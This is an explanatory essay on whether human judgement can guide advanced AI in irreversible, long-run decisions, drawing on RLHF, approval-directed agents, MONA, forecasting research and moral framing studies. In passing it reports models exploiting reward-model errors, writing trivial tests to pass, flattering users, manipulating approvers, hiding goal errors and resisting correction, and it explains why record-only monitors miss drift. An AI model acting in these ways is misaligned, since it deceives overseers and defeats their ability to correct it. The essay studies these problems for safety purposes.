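# Whether human judgement can guide an advanced AI's long-run, high-stakes decisions

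## What does it mean for human judgement to be an AI's reference?

An AI's reference is the standard people use to choose or correct its decisions. For much of what AI systems do, developers use human judgement as that standard. People rate a model's answers during training, approve or reject the steps it proposes, keep the power to stop it, and supply the aims it should serve. Many plans for making far more capable AI safe also rely on human judgement as the reference. An evaluator is a person whose ratings shape the system in training, or whose approval or veto it must obey.

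Evaluators do best when they can inspect the work and soon see its results. Some decisions that people may one day hand to capable AI allow neither. They are irreversible and unprecedented, and their effects last for decades. Whether human judgement can still guide an AI in such decisions depends first on what the judgement is for.

### Four roles

Human judgement enters at four points, and a mistake does different damage at each.

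The most familiar role is that of a training signal, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method, describe three steps. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a reward model to the choices, that is, a second model that gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that only the gap between two scores matters:

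P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from the model that the first step produced. The scores are only estimates, and without the penalty the model will learn to exploit their errors. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy signal, since nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's answers. Some later methods need fewer human comparisons. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against written principles. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that the model's behaviour then depends on how good those principles are. Developers still use human feedback, however, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude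 Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material.

A second role for human judgement is to approve single actions. An evaluator rates a proposed action by the results she expects, before anyone knows the actual results.

Having the final say over plans means having the authority to approve, change or stop a decision without the AI overriding it. A mistaken approval takes effect at once, whereas an annotator's mistake is one data point among thousands. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are running. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a preprint on oversight, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that whoever approves a decision needs evidence, time and the power to act. They also prove that if two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other,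 a monitor that reads only the record cannot be right about both. They give the example of a bibliography, where an invented reference can look exactly like a real one and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. Li and colleagues state the result for automated monitors, but it applies equally to a person who knows a plan only through the AI's own briefing, however long she studies it.

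Lastly, human judgement can be the source of the values the AI serves. In this role, people set the goal rather than check work against it. Li and colleagues argue that setting and revising goals must stay with people or institutions even where machines do all the routine checking.

A single AI system can rely on the judgement of different people in different roles. Paid annotators may have shaped how it answers, an operator may approve its steps, a minister may be able to halt it, and a population may be the source of the values it should serve. Evidence that people do badly in one role doesn't necessarily show that they do badly in another. For example, someone who can't tell good code from bad may know very well what she wants the program to do.

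### The approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 an AI that would run on approval alone. An approval-directed agent works as follows:

1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. For each action, it estimates the rating that a particular evaluator would give "if he considered it at length".
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating, and starts again at the next choice.

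In one version the evaluator imagines being asked how good the action is on a scale from 0 to 1, with a few hours to decide. He rarely has to answer in fact, since the agent predicts what he would say. Such an agent playing chess makes the moves that the evaluator thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Its decisions are limited by the weaker of the two parties, and Christiano accepted that price for a gentler kind of failure. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. An agent with a careless evaluator would, he expected, merely perform listlessly until someone noticed. (The expectation is weaker for an agent that searches hard, because it will also find the actions that the evaluator overrates.)

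The ratings have to show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose the agent can cross a bridge that has a one per cent chance of collapsing, or take a slow detour, and believes that the evaluator would know whether the bridge will hold. If he gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. It still drives across if he always gives the detour 0.9. It takes the detour only if the detour's rating is above 0.99, which means rating a collapse as more than a hundred times as bad as a delay. RLHF has a related weakness, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons whose result is nearly certain provide little information. If every annotator prefers a delay to a collapse, their votes can hardly show whether the collapse is a hundred times worse or a million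 times worse, and in a high-stakes decision that difference may determine which action is best.

The definition depends heavily on the word "considered", which leaves open how long the evaluator thinks, what he knows, and who helps him. Christiano favoured a few hours under normal conditions because a short reflection is easy to predict, while a very long one might change the thinker's priorities or lead him to conclusions he would now find bizarre. Yet a few hours is very little for a question that has occupied philosophers for centuries. The evaluator's own situation also matters. The short research note *models of preferences in distant situations* distinguishes the judgement a person would make inside a distant situation from the judgement she makes about it today, and the two can disagree. With enough added time and information, the reference becomes idealised judgement, which is what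 people would judge if they were better informed and reasoned better. This may differ from anything a living person would say.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned approval of actions into a training method called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow from it later. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, made without seeing what actually happens. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It learned to write trivial tests under ordinary training. MONA lowered its measured reward but raised its score on a separate set of good tests.

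The method achieves this safety by relying on the overseer's foresight, so the agent learns to look only as far ahead as its overseer can, even when a decision's effects unfold over fifty years. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already observed that short-sighted training of this kind leaves the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer consult a prediction market or commission a research project, which may help, but they concede that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

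### Decisions that do not correct the judge

Much human expertise depends on correction. A lender learns within a few years which borrowers default, and lends differently. Christiano's post on *low stakes alignment* describes when developers can correct an AI in a similar way. He calls stakes low if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, collect the new cases and retrain it.

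Christiano gives a rough bound on the loss compared with a well-aligned system. The loss should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the total value, k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a case, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as decisions accumulate. The proof covers only simple learning problems, and for neural networks Christiano offers a plausibility argument.

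A long-run, high-stakes decision makes every term unfavourable. Nobody can undo the choice, so ρ is close to everything at stake. The outcome arrives after the judge has retired or died, so k is longer than the whole series of decisions. T is one or nearly one, and there are no past cases for a person or a machine to learn from. Retraining normally corrects for distributional shift, the difference between the situations in which a judge learned to judge and those the judge faces later, but here there is no second round in which to retrain. Looking only for dramatic single choices is also unsafe, since *low stakes alignment* acknowledges that a society can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

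Take an AI that must recommend whether a government should start an irreversible programme of imperfect brain emulation, the copying of people's minds into computers with some loss. Nobody can do this today. Suppose that the copies neither age nor fall ill, so that the programme would prevent most deaths and a great deal of suffering. Suppose too that scanning destroys the original brain, that the copies' personalities shift a little, and that they forget whatever happened more than a year ago and keep only recordings of it. A yes or no to this programme bundles together judgements of three kinds:

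- A forecast of what will happen. Will the memory loss get worse? Who will control the hardware in forty years, and will anyone remain outside it?
- A valuation of the result. How good is a life with recordings in place of memories, and does the copy's survival count as the survival of the person?
- A comparison with the alternatives. Waiting twenty years for better scanning would spare people the loss, and many would die in the meantime.

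The division isn't exact. Whether the copies are conscious looks like a question of fact, which would put it with the forecast, but perhaps no observation could settle it. The division is still useful because a person can be good at one of these tasks and very bad at another.

### What reliability means

A judge is reliable on a kind of question, under given conditions, to the extent that her answers are correct by whatever standard applies to that question. The conditions include how much time she has, what she knows, and who chose what she sees. Her answers can be wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

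Random error leads the same person to answer the same question differently on different occasions, for no reason she would endorse. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap in the formula above by an annotator's reliability, β. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices follow the scores more closely. Random error is the easy kind to handle because it averages out. With a score gap of 1 and β = 1, a single annotator picks the better answer about 73 per cent of the time, while a majority of 25 independent annotators does so more than 99 per cent of the time.

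Averaging people's ratings does not remove systematic bias, because the errors lean the same way. If all raters slightly overrate answers that agree with them, averaging a thousand ratings will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. RLHF can teach models to tell users what they want to hear, and Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a case in which the human ratings themselves were the wrong target.

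A situation is morally underdefined when it is so new that people's existing values don't settle what is right. A life in which recordings serve as memories may be an example. Annotators will still choose one of two options, and the fitting procedure will still produce a score. Plain disagreement is different, because each person has a firm view and the views conflict. Somebody must then decide what Liu and colleagues call the target of estimation, which could be an average, a separate score for each group or person, or some compromise.

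If a judge can be manipulated, someone else can choose her answer by choosing what she sees. She may judge emulation soundly after a neutral briefing and badly after one that a capable system has tuned to win her consent. Her reliability depends on who briefs her, so a test under friendly conditions will overstate it. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, the researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed human values as changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined. A single judgement can have several of these problems at once.

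### Can values be wrong?

All this assumes that something makes an answer correct. For forecasts, it is what eventually happens. For valuations, a serious objection is that human values are themselves the standard, so they cannot fail to meet it. On this view, if a woman's preferences rank two alien futures arbitrarily, that ranking is still what she prefers, so it cannot be wrong. Whatever people value for its own sake is arbitrary in the same way, since they have no further reason for valuing it.

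The least demanding reply is that human judgements can be inconsistent. Someone who ranks the emulation programme above waiting, waiting above a ban, and a ban above the programme cannot act on all of these rankings, and we can show her this without an outside standard. But this test doesn't identify which ranking she should give up, and a fanatic with consistent rankings would pass it.

Later regret is stronger evidence against a choice because it comes from the person who made it. But a lack of regret may not show that the choice was good. Emulated copies of people, for example, might report no regret only because the copying removed whatever in them would have minded.

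Another reply is that the standard is what she would conclude after reflection. Her present values can then be wrong by her own standard, but someone must choose the method of reflection, and different methods may lead to different conclusions. Moral realists don't need such a method, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, those truths are the firmest standard available, but there is no agreed way to find out what they are.

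None of these replies defeats the objection for a person whose values are strange, stable and consistent. But the objection protects only values, and what an AI receives is answers, such as clicks, ratings and signatures. Answers shift with the wording of a question and with who writes the briefing, and hardly anyone would say that the wording was part of what they valued. A valuation can therefore count as unreliable, without any appeal to moral truth, if it changes when someone repeats the question, rephrases it without changing its meaning, or has a different author write the briefing from the same facts. Such a valuation gives an AI very little to follow, though one that passes these tests may still be mistaken.

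## How well do people foresee the effects of choices that play out over decades?

The forecast is the easiest of the three judgements in the brain-emulation decision to test, because people can eventually check it against what happened. But testing forecasts that span decades requires someone to record precise predictions, keep them for a generation and then score them, and hardly anyone has done this.

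### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019) studied the accuracy of past forecasts of ten years or more for a grantmaker that relies on such forecasts, and reported the results in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He read earlier evaluations and commissioned a new one, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for instance, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be.

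Some long-range forecasts were precise enough to check, such as a 1972 prediction that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence but not for someone who claimed 90. There was also rarely a simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Without one, a correct forecast may only show that the question was easy, such as whether the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

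The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 experts to put probabilities on fixed sets of outcomes, such as whether a ruling party would lose its majority. Specialists struggled to beat people forecasting outside their own field, or a simple rule that extrapolated how often such events happen. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common reading that experts do no better than chance, and add that the book had no real evidence on horizons beyond five years. Accuracy was lower for the longer forecasts than for the short ones, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed.

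### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also collected some longer forecasts, and by 2022 all the 10-year and 25-year ones had come due. A group of 13 people in 1988 and another of 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the participants counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine as specialists on borders.

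Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The base-rate rule in the table assigns every case a probability equal to how often such changes occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

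| Question and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base-rate rule | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

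On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about half that of the base-rate rule, even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to those that did not. On borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters, and the forecasters' lead over the base-rate rule shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that specialists may have had an advantage on proliferation because it is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important.

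The good result rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving matters so that forecasters would have some chance of success, and they concede that the questions were easy and came from a calm period. More careful work might do better, since participants spent about a minute on each country and had to round any probability below 10 per cent up or down. Long-range foresight therefore seems possible on some questions. But these questions concerned kinds of events that had happened before, such as states building nuclear weapons or losing provinces, and none concerned the effects of a particular choice.

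### Why error grows with distance

A long-run plan usually depends on a chain of events. If it has ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to go as foreseen, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. For the whole plan to be 90 per cent likely to succeed, each step would have to be about 99 per cent likely. Small misjudgements also compound. If the true figure for each step is 85 per cent rather than 90, the plan's chance of success falls from about 35 per cent to about 20 per cent.

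The steps in a real plan are seldom independent. If all ten depend on one stable government, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the whole plan's chance of success could be as high as 90 per cent. People can also repair a plan when a step goes wrong, which is how many projects survive bad forecasts. An irreversible programme offers fewer chances for repair, and its planners may have overlooked some steps altogether.

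People also tend to underestimate how fast risk builds up. A country with a 10 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years has a 41 per cent chance over 25 years, if the risk stays constant. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters whose first estimate was 10 per cent or more mostly gave estimates for longer periods that were lower than this calculation implies. The forecasters may have expected the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues think it more likely that they stayed too close to their first number.

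Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to score because a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the other forecasters put it at 18. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, there would have been about a 28 per cent chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

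### Forecasts of AI progress

Any long-run decision made now also depends on what AI will be able to do, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and subject experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely.

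The next round of forecasts was also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

Expecting faster change in every field would not have fixed this, because the 2022 group overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to remove several hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was about ten thousand. Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, although taking the group's median improved accuracy considerably.

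In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with the institute's staff, some experts suggest that the misses on AI may amount to a single mistake, since AI abilities rise together. If so, the record is less damning than it looks, but a single mistake about AI would still spoil every step of a decades-long plan that depends on AI.

### AI against human forecasters

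AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about current events. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this in July 2026, based on its own ongoing test, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

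The parity claim has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of ForecastBench is a snapshot from 2024, though Good Judgment is a human forecasting firm with an interest in the answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, analysed the benchmark's market questions, where forecasters can see the current market price, and found that none of the 527 forecasters, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price.

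*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the most recent direct contest, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of them ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

All this evidence concerns the near future. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved within about five months. Researchers could avoid the wait by testing AI on older questions, but a model may have learned the answers in training, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust such tests. Astral Codex Ten describes a better version, in which researchers would first remove everything an AI knows about modern events.

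Choices also require a harder kind of forecast, because a person deciding whether to start the emulation programme needs to know what will happen if it goes ahead and what will happen if it does not. About a year before the post, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on plain ones, and its staff still placed them below top superforecasters on these questions. Even a correct "if" forecast can mislead. The economy may do badly after one party wins because a slump helped that party to win, in which case a correct forecast of the bad economy is no guide to the effect of the party's policies. The institute is studying the difference between what follows a choice and what the choice causes, using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one move and watch what follows. Forecasts about irreversible choices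 in a society can never be checked this way, because nobody can go back and choose differently.

### Forecasts of one's own feelings

A decision-maker has to predict, among other things, how people will feel about living with the result. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1998 that when people predict their own later feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting, they expect bad events to hurt for longer than they do. In one of their studies, assistant professors predicted that failing to get tenure, a permanent post, would leave them much less happy for about five years. But former assistant professors who had failed to get it in the previous five years were not reliably less happy than those who had succeeded.

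Gilbert and Wilson offer two main explanations. People think about the event and forget that the rest of their lives will go on affecting their mood. They also overlook how readily they will come to terms with a loss.

In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that part of the effect comes from how researchers measured it. A voter who is asked how she will feel if her candidate loses may describe how she will feel about the loss. If a researcher later asks only how she feels in general, her answer will sound milder, and her forecast will look exaggerated even if it was accurate. Levine's team found that people predicted their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the effect also appears in studies without this mismatch. The effect is probably real but smaller than the early results suggested.

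These studies deal with elections, exams, jobs and romances, which people have seen others go through. Someone asked to value a life with recordings in place of memories has far less to go on. There is no good reason to assume that the usual bias would run in the same direction in a case this strange. If it did, she would overestimate how long the loss would trouble her and reject a change she could have lived with.

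### Can an AI do the forecasting and leave the valuing to people?

One reply to all this is to divide the work. In standard decision theory, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. An AI could supply the probabilities P, and people could supply only the values V(o). The split has a real attraction, because people mix the two. Tetlock and colleagues call it quite common for forecasters to shade their probabilities to avoid whichever mistake they would find more distasteful. Someone who never gives a probability cannot shade it.

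Human judgement works well where outcomes are familiar and the forecasts have a track record, as when a town chooses the height of a flood barrier. An AI can estimate how often the river would overtop each design, and engineers can check its method against past floods. Residents know what a flooded house is like, or can ask a neighbour, and can decide how much they would pay to avoid one.

With the emulation programme, people would first have to decide whether to believe the forecast. No AI has a record of forecasts over forty years, and a good record over five months may be a poor substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks to humanity among participants in its 2022 tournament. If two equally accurate systems disagreed about life in 2070, people could not tell from their records which to trust. The people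 who were supposed only to value the outcomes would then have to do part of the forecasting themselves.

An AI also can't report everything about an outcome, and choosing well what to include depends on knowing what people care about. A report on emulation might cover lifespans, hardware failures and crime rates but leave out whether the copies still grieve for anybody. People can ask about the things they know are important, but in an unprecedented case they may not know what those are.

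The division fails most clearly when nobody knows what it is like to live with the outcome, because judging the outcome's value then requires a forecast too. For common experiences such as illness, migration or losing a job, an AI could draw on reports from many people who have had them. Gilbert and colleagues found in 2009 that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the same man than from his profile and photograph. No one has yet lived as an imperfect copy, so the AI would have to predict what the copies will report. Even if it correctly predicts that nine in ten will call themselves content, the copying itself may have produced that answer, as with a lack of regret, and a person who has never lived such a life has to decide how much the copies' contentment should count.

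## Do human values still give answers in situations nobody has lived through?

Even with a perfect forecast of the brain-emulation programme, people would still have to judge how good a life would be that nobody has lived. Whether they can do so depends on how far their values apply beyond the situations that formed them. Machine-learning systems have a similar problem, and often fail when their inputs differ from their training data (distributional shift).

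### From machines to people

Developers train a model by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples. This doesn't guarantee that it will do well on inputs unlike those examples. Suppose a model has to learn a rule that turns a number x into a number y, and x is between 0 and 1 in every example. The rules y = x and y = x − x²/1000 differ by at most 0.001 in that range, so slightly noisy examples can't be used to tell which is right. At x = 1,000, however, the first rule gives 1,000 and the second gives 0. The model will still produce an answer there, often with no sign that the answer is unreliable.

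People who search for failures can also find them very close to familiar inputs. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They call such inputs adversarial examples.

The cryptographer Wei Dai argues that human values have the same weakness. He used to think of people's bad judgements as like software bugs, which cause trouble in a few rare cases. The comparison with machine learning persuaded him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define set of possible situations, and often behave badly outside it. He suspects that their valuations in those other situations are more or less random. He thinks a random response doesn't count as someone's real values and an AI shouldn't try to maximise it, which gives him a reply to the objection that human values can't be wrong because they are the standard.

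Dai warns that well-meaning AIs could corrupt people's values by accident. They might give people so much power, or such strange surroundings, that moral thinking can't keep up. They might offer pleasures that some part of a person cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a milder form. Even an honest attempt to find out what people want most could end up finding options they overrate, and an AI asked for moral arguments could produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but he expects AI to speed up technology more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle it. An AI that accounted for this danger might still be unable to avoid it, since merely asking a person for guidance could change her values.

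People could also use AI to corrupt each other's values on purpose. In a world of many AIs with different owners, each owner can gain by shifting other people's values in his favour, and Dai thinks that attack is easier than defence. An attacker can check whether his target has adopted the belief he wanted, and his AI can learn from the result. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful argument, and nobody has a simple test for that. She could refuse all outside messages, but then she would also stop learning from other people. That is a great loss for someone who thinks her own values still need work, though a small one for someone who is certain of a few simple values.

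All this rests on an analogy with image classifiers, and the analogy can't establish where human values stop giving answers. The cases themselves are better evidence of that.

### Three readings of a distant preference

Suppose an AI has to work out how a rich man would want to handle money if he were poor. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on how an AI could learn human values, distinguishes three things it might go by:

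- What the man would judge if he really were poor. He would put spending before saving.
- What he now says he would judge. He says that he would put saving first.
- What he says on the basis of a false picture. He says that he would ask his personal accountant for the best savings plan for poor people.

The answer about the accountant seems easy to discard because we know that poor people don't have personal accountants. In an unprecedented situation, there may be nobody who knows which parts of what a person imagines are false. For example, a woman might imagine that living as an emulation whose memories are recordings would be like watching old home videos, and no one can yet tell her whether she is right.

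The man doesn't now hold the preference he would have if he were poor, and he may never hold it, though it may seem to be his true preference. It also depends on how he became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each leave him with different preferences. If the AI can influence which of these happens, it can choose the preferences it will later have to satisfy.

His present statement avoids that problem, because he holds the view today. But he would change his mind if he became poor, and an AI that had fixed on his earlier view would then hold him to a rule he rejected. Similarly, a ban that people adopt today out of horror at emulation might bind later people who see nothing horrible in it.

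Armstrong wants a method of combining a person's preferences that gives an acceptable result whichever reading gets priority. Where the preferences stay ambiguous, he suggests avoiding the situation, a proposal covered in a later section.

### Morally underdefined situations

Armstrong's favourite example of a morally underdefined situation is also a legal one. When southern states began to leave the United States in 1860, the constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether it gave the president power to prevent it. The question had never come up. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop it. Lawyers could extend the existing precedents in more than one direction, and Armstrong thinks the same is true of people's values.

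A situation becomes underdefined when it separates things that have always gone together, not merely when it is far from present experience. Armstrong points out that a future with spaceships and today's morality would pose no special problem. But survival, for example, has always meant the same body, the same brain and mostly the same memories, so nobody has had to decide which of them matters. Imperfect emulation would force people to decide, and a wrong answer could be disastrous because emulation offers an enormous good but may also bring an enormous loss.

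Population ethics, the study of how to value worlds with different numbers of people, supplies a case simple enough to calculate. One theory ranks worlds by their total welfare and another by their average welfare. As long as the number of people stays the same, the total is just the average multiplied by a constant, so the two theories agree about every choice. They can disagree once the number changes:

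| | Smaller world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| Welfare of each person | 80 | 0.1 |
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average welfare | 80 | 0.1 |

The larger world, where life is barely worth living, is better according to the total theory, but the smaller one is 800 times better according to the average theory.

An AI that learned its values from everyday human choices could hardly discover which theory people hold. Suppose it scores a world of N people with average welfare a by the formula N^α × a, and has to estimate α from what people choose. At α = 1 the score is total welfare, at α = 0 it is the average, and values in between are compromises. When two options contain the same number of people, N^α is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice reveals nothing about α. The two worlds in the table score equally when

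80 × (10^10)^α = 0.1 × (10^13)^α,

which gives 10^(3α) = 800, or α ≈ 0.97. An AI with an estimate of 1 would choose the larger world, and an AI with an estimate of 0.95 would choose the smaller. Yet if a policy adds one per cent to the population at the same average welfare, the score rises by 1 per cent at α = 1 and by 0.95 per cent at α = 0.95. It would be very hard to detect such a small difference in human behaviour.

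Many people would say they need no formula to see that the larger world is worse, which is why philosophers call the opposite view the repugnant conclusion. They may well be right, but their reaction doesn't give an AI a rule for the next case. Average welfare can't be that rule without further argument, because by that measure a single person at 81 is better than ten billion people at 80, which also looks absurd. Nobody has experience of ten trillion people either, so people may be reacting more to the picture of one drab life than to the number of lives. Armstrong worries that people might create such a world on the basis of a theory, and only afterwards find an argument against the theory.

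### When the wording changes the answer

If human values don't settle what to do in strange situations, something else must determine the answers people give. One candidate is the wording of the question, which psychologists have tested by describing the same options in different ways. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it.

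That effect is unusually large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the groups' average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.22 means that a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if wording had no effect.

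Even professional philosophers' moral judgements can depend on the order in which they read the cases. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with other people on dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In one well-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can push a man in front of it. Many philosophers think the push is worse, because it uses the man's death as the means of saving the others. The order in which people read such cases affected whether they judged them morally equal. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reported that 54 per cent of philosophers judged them equal in one order and 73 per cent in the other. Among those with doctorates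 in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They told half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering. On rescue problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described people dying, and 32 per cent when they described people being saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. Neither reflection, familiarity with the problem nor claimed expertise on it reduced the effect of wording.

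The participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to prefer the certain option under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact. Some of the results on philosophers have also weakened. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. After one order, 62 per cent agreed that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent after the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, no real difference. A later comparison, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, also favours the experts somewhat. By a strict criterion, only disease-type wording affected the philosophers' judgements, while laypeople also responded to whether an act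 was described as saving or killing.

*Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) separates two lines of research on unstable judgement. The research on framing has held up, though researchers dispute how much framing matters, while the research on priming, the supposed power of barely noticeable cues to change what people think, has not.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that framing matters less than critics suppose. If 88 per cent of one group agree with a statement and 66 per cent of another group agree when it is framed differently, she infers that the framing determined about 22 per cent of the answers. Averaging over the studies that found an effect, she estimates that about 80 per cent of judgements would have been the same under the other frame. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between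 groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. If a new wording moves 30 people in a hundred from no to yes and 10 from yes to no, the totals differ by only 20, although 40 people have changed their answer. For this reason Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers also need to show both versions to the same people. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles that had done so, and the effect appeared there too.

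Demaree-Cotton also has a better argument. She expects everyday moral judgements to be steadier than the experiments suggest, because framing outside ethics has less influence on people who hold strong attitudes or are personally involved, and the moral experiments mostly use bizarre dilemmas about which few people have firm views. This is a good defence of ordinary morality, but it weakens the case for relying on human judgement in unprecedented cases, which are far more like the bizarre dilemmas than like everyday life. For example, someone writing a briefing on emulation could truthfully describe the programme as rescuing people from death, or as destroying their brains and making altered copies.

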